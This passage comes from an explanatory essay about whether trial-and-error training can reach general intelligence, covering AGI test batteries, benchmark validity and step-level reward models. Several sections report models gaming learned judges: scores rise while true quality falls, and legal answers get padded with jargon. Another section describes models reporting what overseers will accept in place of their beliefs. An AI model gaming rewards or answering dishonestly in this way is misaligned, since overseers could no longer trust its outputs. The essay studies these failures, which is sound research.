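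Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI by learning from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Van Rooij and colleagues make her job easier than a real engineer's in several ways:

- The data contain no errors, and she can collect as many examples as she has time for.
- She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.
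- At least one program that behaves in a sufficiently human-like way exists and fits in her computer's memory.

Her program also has to meet only a very low standard:

$$q \ge \frac{h}{b} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here q is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation, b is the number of possible behaviours, and h is the number that a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour blindly. The required improvement over that chance is ε(n), where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. It may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. If there are 1,024 possible behaviours and 4 are human-like, blind guessing succeeds 0.39% of the time. With situations of 1,000 bits and ε(n) = 1/n, Dr. Ingenia's program would have to succeed only 0.49% of the time. Her method needs only a non-negligible chance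 of producing such a program.

To prove that no fast method can do this, van Rooij and colleagues connect the task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and must decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. An earlier result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that distinguishing these two cases is intractable, even though they are very different.

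Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method on them several times, and test the resulting programs on new strings. Her method would sometimes find a program that beat chance if a perfect program existed, but never if none did. The solver could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia cannot have such a method.

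Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that dividing cognition into parts would not help. If engineers could quickly model the separate capacities and join the models together, they could build the whole quickly, which the theorem rules out. If this were right, much of the argument for a limit would be unnecessary, because neither training on parts nor training on the whole could work at any useful scale. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that current systems look impressive, but predict that rigorous tests will always reveal large differences from human behaviour.

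### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy objects that the proof never uses facts about human behaviour. Perfect-vs-Chance can supply almost any pattern of strings and labels, and the solver's trick works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can learn from all of them. But she needed a method for learning human behaviour, which is much more orderly. Human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore work well on human behaviour and fail on the patterns in the proof.

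Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the pictures in ImageNet". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those pictures is intractable, yet neural networks have been doing it since 2012. The same reasoning would even apply to deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above a fixed level, which is trivial to learn.

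The theorem establishes that no fast method can learn every pattern of this kind, but it does not imply that any particular pattern is hard to learn. For example, deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once is very hard in general but easy if each condition involves only two variables.

The proof only covers patterns for which a computer can generate examples efficiently, so one could reply that they are not completely arbitrary. Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and colleagues treat this restriction as significant. But the restriction still allows patterns unlike anything people do, such as labels that a cryptographic function has scrambled so that nobody can work backwards from them.

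Another way to repair the proof would be to find some human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a scrambled label. Such behaviour may exist, since people can follow complicated algorithms. Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough. People have limited working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. A complete record of their behaviour would include the written steps, which might make the calculation much easier to learn. A successful repair would have to describe human behaviour precisely and prove that this pattern is hard to learn. It would probably also have to allow for learning methods whose inductive biases suit the pattern.

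Van Rooij and colleagues say that their simplifications make the result a lower bound, so that building a real AI must be at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's task. Guerzhoy answers that requiring Dr. Ingenia's method to handle arbitrary patterns makes her task harder in another way, which could outweigh the simplifications. Guerzhoy claims only that the proof does not rule out machines learning human-level cognition, not that they can learn it.

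Even a repaired proof might not apply to general intelligence. The theorem measures how often a program does something a person might do, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition measures success at reaching goals. AlphaZero would score lower on the theorem's measure whenever it found a good move that no human would play.

The theorem also depends on an unproven assumption that most computer scientists believe, usually stated as P ≠ NP. Roughly, it means that computers cannot quickly solve some problems whose solutions they can quickly check. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) uses this assumption to connect the mathematics with evolution. If human minds arose through ordinary physical processes, and producing such minds is intractable, then either P = NP or human intelligence was an exponentially unlikely accident. A selection effect could explain why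 we observe such an accident, but Guerzhoy thinks it makes more sense to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe the accident happened.

Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem is about learning from examples of human behaviour, and evolution had no such examples. That would protect the theorem, but not their broader claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable, because evolution did create it. To defend that claim, they would have to argue that evolution on Earth was extraordinarily lucky.

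## Dividing general intelligence into separately tested abilities

Psychologists have tested people's abilities one at a time for more than a century, whereas evolution never tested memory, planning or language separately. Their results provide an existing way to divide intelligence into parts, as premise 2 requires. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts these results for machines. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

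### Ten abilities borrowed from psychology

The proposal relies on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has shaped almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals. The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads are also good at jigsaw-like puzzles, both tests may draw on one underlying ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of the theory with more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, 16 broad ones above them, and a single factor for general intelligence at the top.

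Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical and sensory abilities such as smell and touch, and arranged the rest into ten groups, each worth 10% of the total. The table lists examples of the tests and the points that two OpenAI models earned.

| Ability | Examples of what the tests require | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Top marks on exams that American high school students take for college credit | 8 | 9 |
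| Reading and writing | Writing a graded essay, finding typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic questions, finding the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, answering questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
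| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, answering factual questions without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Folding a shape mentally, drawing a labeled diagram | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing noisy speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting to a flash, copying text | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Most abilities divide further. Reasoning, for example, consists of deduction, induction, planning, working out what other people believe, and adaptation. The adaptation test, for which GPT-5 received no points, is a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer a hidden rule from feedback and notice when it changes.

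These scores are now old. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* used the published table in November. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared results for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence. It found evidence of several proposed components, including a score of 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but nobody had directly tested the model on some of the others. The mathematics result would not raise the total, because GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics.

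Long-term memory is harder to score on newer systems. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) gave models tasks that depended on facts from earlier sessions. Without an added memory module, even Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 completed none of them. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers had checked that those facts did not leak into the new session. A model's memory score therefore depends on whether the tester counts the module as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such additions, arguing that very long inputs and external search can hide a missing ability. They disable external tools in the memory storage tests.

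### Why one test reveals more about a person than a machine

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Suppose scores on each of ten abilities follow a bell curve. If the abilities were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, 1 person in 11 would be.

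Psychologists disagree about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. One explanation is that a single general factor contributes to every test, and another is that abilities support one another. Fourati (2025) favours the second in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, citing evidence that poor working memory or slow processing can hold back reasoning and learning. Either way, a short test of pattern puzzles can predict a lot about how someone will do on other tests.

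A machine's abilities need not follow the same pattern, because they depend on how people built and trained it. Training on text can teach a model mathematics without giving it any way to remember yesterday's conversation. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage, which would be a very strange combination in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point about reasoning tests, which is why they gave reasoning no more weight than the other abilities.

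Abilities correlate across AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which many abilities improved together as pretraining computation increased. But this pattern supports predictions only about abilities that improve with more pretraining. Inferring that a model has a good memory because it reasons well would repeat the mistake people made about chess computers.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

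Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed a different division for Google DeepMind. One of them is Shane Legg, whose 2007 definition of intelligence with Hutter deliberately avoided listing abilities. Their framework has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
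- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

It adds problem solving and social cognition, which require a system to use several basic faculties together.

Testers would give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a high school education. The resulting profile shows the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty, with no overall total. One of the example profiles is above the human median on all ten faculties, which would not be true of most people even if the abilities were strongly correlated. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, and to give people the same tools. They measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

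The profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks insufficient and found large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a $200,000 contest to create tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps.

The two lists show how much choice is involved in dividing intelligence. Mathematics and speed make up a fifth of the total for Hendrycks and colleagues, but neither is one of DeepMind's faculties. DeepMind includes metacognition, which is not among Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but it gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so a program that scored zero on that half could not get above 50%, however well it reasoned.

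Both proposals support the part of premise 2 about measurement, since their creators found they had to divide general intelligence to test it. They do not show that developers must divide it to produce it. GPT-5 was built before Hendrycks and colleagues published their battery of tests, so its developers cannot have trained it on the whole battery, yet it scored seven points higher than GPT-4 for reasoning. This is only weak evidence against premise 2, because several of the component tests were already public.

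Premise 3 is a more serious problem for the battery. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that, under this definition, breadth means covering the listed abilities and does not require success in unfamiliar conditions. A system could conceivably earn 100% with a separate specialised method for each test and still cope badly with new kinds of task. Chollet's puzzles are meant to measure how well a system handles such tasks. Some of the battery's tests do combine abilities. Following a film, for instance, takes vision, hearing and working memory. DeepMind's two composite faculties are a more direct attempt to test such combinations.

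### Does a test measure the ability in its name?

Premise 3 can also apply to a single ability. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. A reasoning test has little construct validity if a model can pass by remembering the answers.

One way to check whether a test measures the intended ability is to compare it with other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard requirements. Suppose three tests are all meant to measure mathematical reasoning. Models that do well on one should do well on the other two, a requirement called convergent validity. Scores on the three should also correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on a vocabulary test, which is called discriminant validity. If all four sets of scores correlate equally well, the mathematics tests may just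 be measuring model size.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well benchmarks for language models meet standards of this kind. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected and examined 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

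| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Error estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |

Even where there was a definition, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

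A benchmark can be valid even if its creators never argue that it is, so these figures do not mean that half of all benchmarks fail to measure what they claim. The judgments were also difficult, and when two reviewers examined the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also left out tests that companies released outside the conferences.

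The review's worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems whose creators presented it as useful for probing informal reasoning. Solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer does not show which skill was missing. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because some of the original questions were in their training data. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but less clearly a valid test of logical reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for the narrower purpose of testing arithmetic, and require checks for memorisation.

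### Combining the scores

Even if all ten tests are valid, their results still have to be combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system can earn 9 points for speed and none for memory storage, and its inability to retain anything new won't be apparent from the total. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

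Fourati proposes replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for n abilities, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which for ten abilities is the tenth root of the product of their scores. As p falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

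Suppose one system scores 70 out of 100 on every ability, and another scores 100 on five abilities, 49 on four, and 4 on long-term memory storage. Both average 70, but the other two methods give the even system a higher score. The last two columns show what the uneven system would gain from five more points on one ability.

| Method | Even system | Uneven system | Gain from improving memory storage from 4 to 9 | Gain from improving another ability from 49 to 54 |
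|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 | 70 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 70 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 70 | 54.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

A generate-and-select loop that maximised the average score would improve whichever abilities were easiest, because a five-point gain counts the same in any ability, and it might leave memory until last. If it maximised the minimum, it would select only changes to the uneven system that improved memory. If it maximised the geometric mean, it would strongly favour improvements in memory but still reward progress in other abilities.

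The stricter methods make premise 4 more of a problem. The even system's minimum stays at 70 unless all ten abilities improve at once, so improving one would not raise the score. If memory storage starts at exactly 0, as GPT-5's did, the geometric mean stays at 0 whatever else improves. A loop that has to discover a working memory by chance then faces much the same problem as one searching for the all-or-nothing bit string.

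To avoid multiplying by zero, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16%, but the exact figure means little because a replacement ten times smaller would lower it to about 12.5%. Fourati's preferred measure averages M over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with 27% and 58% on the ordinary average in Fourati's version of the data. When Fourati simulated raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0% to 30%, its score on the preferred measure rose substantially.

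### A diagnosis or a training target

Defenders of these proposals can reply that a battery of tests is useful even if it does not define intelligence. A low score is often more informative than a high one. A system might get full marks for memory through a trick, but one that forgets everything between sessions clearly lacks an ability people have. Hendrycks and colleagues call their framework a diagnostic tool, and Burnell and colleagues say that such tests can explain failures and guide improvements.

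Diagnosing a missing ability can also let engineers design a solution instead of searching for one. Once they know that a model cannot store new memories, they can try to build a component that does. They would not have to rely on trial and error against an overall score to find that memory is needed. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as the model gains experience.

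Neither group presented its tests as a score to train models on. Hendrycks and colleagues describe theirs as a collection of tasks that people can grade by hand, not an automatic test or a dataset. They usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They warn that companies sometimes inflate results by training on questions similar to a test's, and recommend checking models on reworded versions. Burnell and colleagues want the questions kept private for a similar reason.

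Researchers can end up optimising for a test without training a model on its questions. Bean and colleagues point out that researchers who keep trying to improve on a popular benchmark gradually settle on techniques that suit it. This is a slow generate-and-select loop in which researchers try training methods and select those that score well on the benchmark. Keeping the questions private prevents models from memorising them, but researchers can still use the published results to decide which methods to keep.

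## Scoring the individual steps of reasoning

Developers can also apply premise 2 to a single piece of reasoning by dividing it into steps and scoring each one. If this worked, it would ease the problem in premise 4, because a solution with nine good steps and one bad one would score higher than a solution with ten bad steps.

### A wrong step with a right answer

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while step rewards score each intermediate step. Suppose a model has to find the side of a square whose area is 4, and it writes this:

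| Line of the solution | Outcome reward | Step reward |
|---|---|---|
| Call the side x, so x² = 4. | none | 1 |
| Squaring a number doubles it, so 2x = 4. | none | 0 |
| Therefore x = 2. | 1 | not scored, because an earlier step was wrong |

The answer is right, so the outcome reward makes all three lines more likely, including the false rule in the second. That rule works here only because 2 squared equals 2 doubled. For an area of 9, it gives a side of 4.5 instead of 3. Outcome rewards on squares of many sizes would eventually discourage the rule, but a step reward discourages it the first time it appears and shows where the mistake is.

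An answer key is enough to score a solution's final answer, but scoring an earlier step takes judgment. Developers usually train a model, called a reward model or judge, to do this. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines two kinds: an outcome judge, which estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, and a step judge, which estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the question and the steps before it.

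### The 2023 step-labelling experiment

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to label the steps of solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics questions. A step was positive if it was correct and made progress, negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, for example valid but a poor idea. The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, and they usually stopped at the first negative step. The researchers ended up with about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions.

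Most of those solutions had a wrong final answer but a high rating from the current version of the step judge. The judge must have been wrong about at least one step in each, so these solutions were the most informative to label.

The researchers built the judge by training GPT-4 to predict the label after each step. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that its steps are correct. If the judge gave the three lines about the square 98%, 5% and 90%, the solution would score about 4%. For comparison, they also trained an outcome judge on roughly ten times as many solutions, using only whether each final answer was right.

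The same model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each judge picked the solution it scored highest for each problem. The step judge's picks had the right answer 78.2% of the time. The outcome judge did only slightly better than a majority vote among the solutions. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, the step judge scored 72.9%, the outcome judge 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

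The two judges had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which every judge trained on the same solutions and the large step judge supplied the labels instead of humans. Step labels still worked better. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two methods on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attribute that result to the study's smaller number of step labels.

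However, the researchers never trained the model that wrote the solutions to score higher with the judge. They used the judge only to choose among finished solutions, so the generate-and-select loop ran for only one round. The experiment shows that a step judge can identify good reasoning, but it doesn't show that the judge stays reliable when a model is repeatedly trained to raise its score.

### Why DeepSeek gave up step rewards

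DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried step rewards while developing its model R1 but ended up training it with outcome rewards instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for the change.

First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. A line of algebra is a natural unit, but a doctor's reasoning about two possible diagnoses has no obvious equivalent. Second, intermediate steps are hard to judge. DeepSeek found that labels from models may not be good enough, and that people cannot label enough steps. Even in the example of the square, judging the step is difficult because the equation 2x = 4 is true and only the reason for it is false. Third, a model in training learns to exploit a learned judge, and retraining the judge takes more computing and complicates training.

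DeepSeek saw this kind of exploitation when it used a learned judge to reward helpful answers. The judge's scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of R1's training.

The company also tried a tree search like AlphaZero's. The model divided its answers into parts, and a second model guided the search by estimating how promising each partial answer was. The company planned to train both models on the results and repeat the process.

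One problem was the size of the search space. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model can choose any token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens (Ord's 16 bits per choice), there are about 10⁴⁸ possible sequences of ten tokens, more than the estimated number of chess positions. Most of those sequences are nonsense that a search can ignore, but DeepSeek still had to limit how far the search could branch at each point, and the search could then get stuck on mediocre answers. DeepSeek also had difficulty estimating the value of a partial answer. AlphaZero's estimates improved along with its play, but DeepSeek could not reproduce that cycle with text.

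These failures support premise 2's claim about difficulty, because reasoning did not divide neatly into parts that a test could check. But R1 learned to reason better from final answers alone, on problems whose answers a program could check, which counts against the claim that developers must divide reasoning into parts. DeepSeek used only limited reinforcement learning for tasks such as writing, where it had no reliable way to score the result.

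DeepSeek found step judges useful for ranking finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues had, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation. It does not claim to have shown that these methods can't work.

### What happens when a loop optimises a judge

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a mostly accurate judge can lead a loop astray. A model can produce three answers to a question:

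| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The judge ranks the two common answers correctly and overrates only the rare one. Now suppose a loop generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Answers generated | Average judge's score | Average true quality |
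|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With five answers, the loop usually finds A and seldom finds C. With 100, C turns up 87% of the time and is selected whenever it does. As the number of answers grows, the judge's score keeps rising, while true quality rises and then falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so a judge with 6 billion parameters took their place. Its preferences between pairs of answers became the training data for smaller judges. The researchers then raised a small judge's score, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked what the large judge made of the results. Two formulas fitted the large judge's scores:

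$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here R is the gain in quality, and d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from the original model's. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance.

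Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the judge trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, the judge may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Larger judges and more training data reduced the problem. A penalty for moving too far from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early.

Developers can also retrain the judge on fresh feedback as the model changes. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of retraining add βd log k to the final quality, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Their experiment leaves out mistakes by the people who provide feedback, and its models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately.

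Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the approach in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), using a 70-billion-parameter judge in place of people, and developed a new formula that accounts for how much feedback the smaller judge was trained on. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions fell from 50% to 33% correct on 84 test examples within 30 training steps, while its reward rose. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

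A fall is not inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. The judge's errors do harm when they favour answers that the loop can learn to produce. A judge can therefore be a safe target for training if its errors on those answers are small, or if developers correct them faster than the model can exploit them.

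### Facts that nobody can check

More labels improve a judge only if the labellers can tell which answers are right. Christiano calls information that people cannot check "inaccessible". For example, people can check what someone will say tomorrow, but not what she is thinking. It is also easier to tell whether an argument is convincing than whether it is correct. This is a particular problem for judges that score reasoning steps, because when labellers can't follow the reasoning, their labels reflect only how convincing it seemed.

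Flint's network that predicts the planets' motion shows how this affects training. Suppose its developers don't know Newton's mechanics and want the network to explain the motion as well as predict it. They can check the predictions against observations, but they have no correct explanation to compare with the network's. They can only reward explanations for being short and plausible, so training favours explanations that persuade them, even if the network makes its predictions in a quite different way.

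Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if feedback depends only on a model's behaviour, training cannot guarantee that the model will answer honestly when people cannot check its answers, even if it learns to do so when they can. In one of their examples, a model answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. The developers have no measurements of sunshine, so they cannot directly check its answers about sunshine. One possible model reports what it believes, and another reports whatever the developers would accept as true. If the feedback is always accurate, the two models give the same answers during training and earn the same rewards, so training does not favour the honest one.

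The theorem rules out certainty but does not establish how likely a dishonest model is. It also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings. It is further weakened as an argument against generate-and-select loops because Flint's network predicts the planets well whether or not it can explain them. A defender of the limit can reply that giving correct explanations is part of general intelligence.

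### Judges that write out their reasoning

One response to these problems is to have the judge explain its verdicts. Early judges gave each step only a score. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that these judges generally failed on problems harder than those in MATH and the school-level set GSM8K, and that they did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step.

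*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) describes a judge that writes a rationale for each step before marking it valid or invalid. This lets people see why a step failed. But the judge learned from labels produced by a larger model that had been given the correct final answer, so the judge can inherit that model's mistakes.

Developers can also obtain step labels without having a person or a model judge each step. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a method called Math-Shepherd, which has a model finish a solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This tests whether a step is useful, but a useful step can still be unsound. Continuing from 2x = 4 almost always leads to x = 2, so the step that used the false rule about squares would get a good score.

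Scoring individual steps is also less precise for agents, which take actions such as running commands or editing files. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so a judge has to estimate this from the eventual outcome. This removes much of the advantage of step rewards.

### Training a proof checker

Ten months after the R1 paper, DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which did train a model against a learned judge of reasoning. The goal was a model that could write mathematical proofs, which often have no final number to check.

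Mathematicians first graded proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for mostly sound, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. A language model then learned to write a critique of a proof and predict its grade, with this reward:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Here s is the expert's grade and s′ is the prediction. If the expert gave 0.5 and the checker predicted 1, it earned 0.5.

Under this reward, a checker could earn full marks for giving a flawed proof the right grade, even if it invented the fault it described. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second checker to grade the critiques and included its grades in the reward. The average quality of the critiques, as measured by the second checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first checker's grades for the proofs stayed just as accurate.

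The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them. The proof's grade made up 76% of the model's reward, and the accuracy of its self-assessment made up the other 24%. If a proof was worthless, the model could still earn up to 24% of the full reward by describing the faults accurately, but it earned nothing if it claimed that the proof was perfect.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the researchers kept retraining the checker. They labeled new proofs by running the checker many times on each one and using the second checker to confirm any faults the first flagged. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human graders entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

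The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the learned checker. For the hardest problems, the model kept a pool of proofs, checked each one 64 times, and wrote improved versions for up to 16 rounds.

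Shao and colleagues avoided two of the difficulties DeepSeek had listed for R1. The checker grades a whole proof, so nobody has to define a step, and regular retraining made it harder to exploit. This weakens premise 2, because a loop made reasoning sounder using a single grade for each proof. But mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a fault in a proof, and the whole method started from their grades. It would have less to build on in a subject where experts disagree about what a good argument is.

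### Rubrics for open-ended answers

Many questions, including most requests for medical advice, have neither an answer key nor a proof. For these, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and have a language model mark each criterion as met or not:

$$R = \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_K s_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}$$

Each s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and each w is a weight. Suppose the criteria for an answer about chest pain are telling the patient to get urgent care (weight 5), asking about medication (3) and using clear language (2). An answer that meets the first and third scores 7/10.

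A rubric breaks "good advice" into parts that a model can test, as premise 2 requires, but it omits anything its author did not think of. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" are also a problem, because a model can satisfy them on every question by starting with a tidy bulleted summary.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that training on rubrics produces the same curve as in Gao's experiments. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics, using a weak judge. Every 20 steps, both the weak judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The weak judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. For science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 percentage points. The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but a constant bias could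 not make its score fall while the weak judge's score rose.

To make rubrics harder to exploit, Yang and colleagues randomly removed 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the model could not rely on any one of them. This raised the score from the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4% on science questions, and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. It slowed the decline, but even with about half the criteria removed, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak.

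### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker replaces the learned judge with a program. Lean, the best-known one, accepts a proof that a person or model has written in a special language only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Confident writing does not affect the result, so a search loop can optimise against Lean for much longer than against a learned judge.

Most reasoning, however, is in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. *LeanPRM* tries to combine the two by using Lean to label reasoning steps, then using those labels to train a judge that takes only natural language as input. The labels cost less than an expert's and are more reliable than labels from a model. But this judge is also learned, so a model trained against it could find answers it wrongly accepts.

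*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* instead applies programmed checks to steps outside formal mathematics. Each kind of step has input and output types specified in advance, and a program verifies that the step matches them. If a step should return a list of dates, the check would catch a paragraph of text but not a list of the wrong dates.

Formal checking also depends on what people or models write down. If someone translates only the equations from the square problem into Lean, Lean will accept 2x = 4, because it is true when x is positive and its square is 4. Lean would reject the solution only if the translation included the claim that squaring a number doubles it.

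## Reinforcement learning on language models: what DeepSeek-R1 showed

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem even when nobody has translated the reasoning into Lean. DeepSeek used such checks to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. R1-Zero learned almost entirely from whether its final answers were right, with no worked solutions to imitate and no rewards for individual steps.

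### How R1-Zero learned

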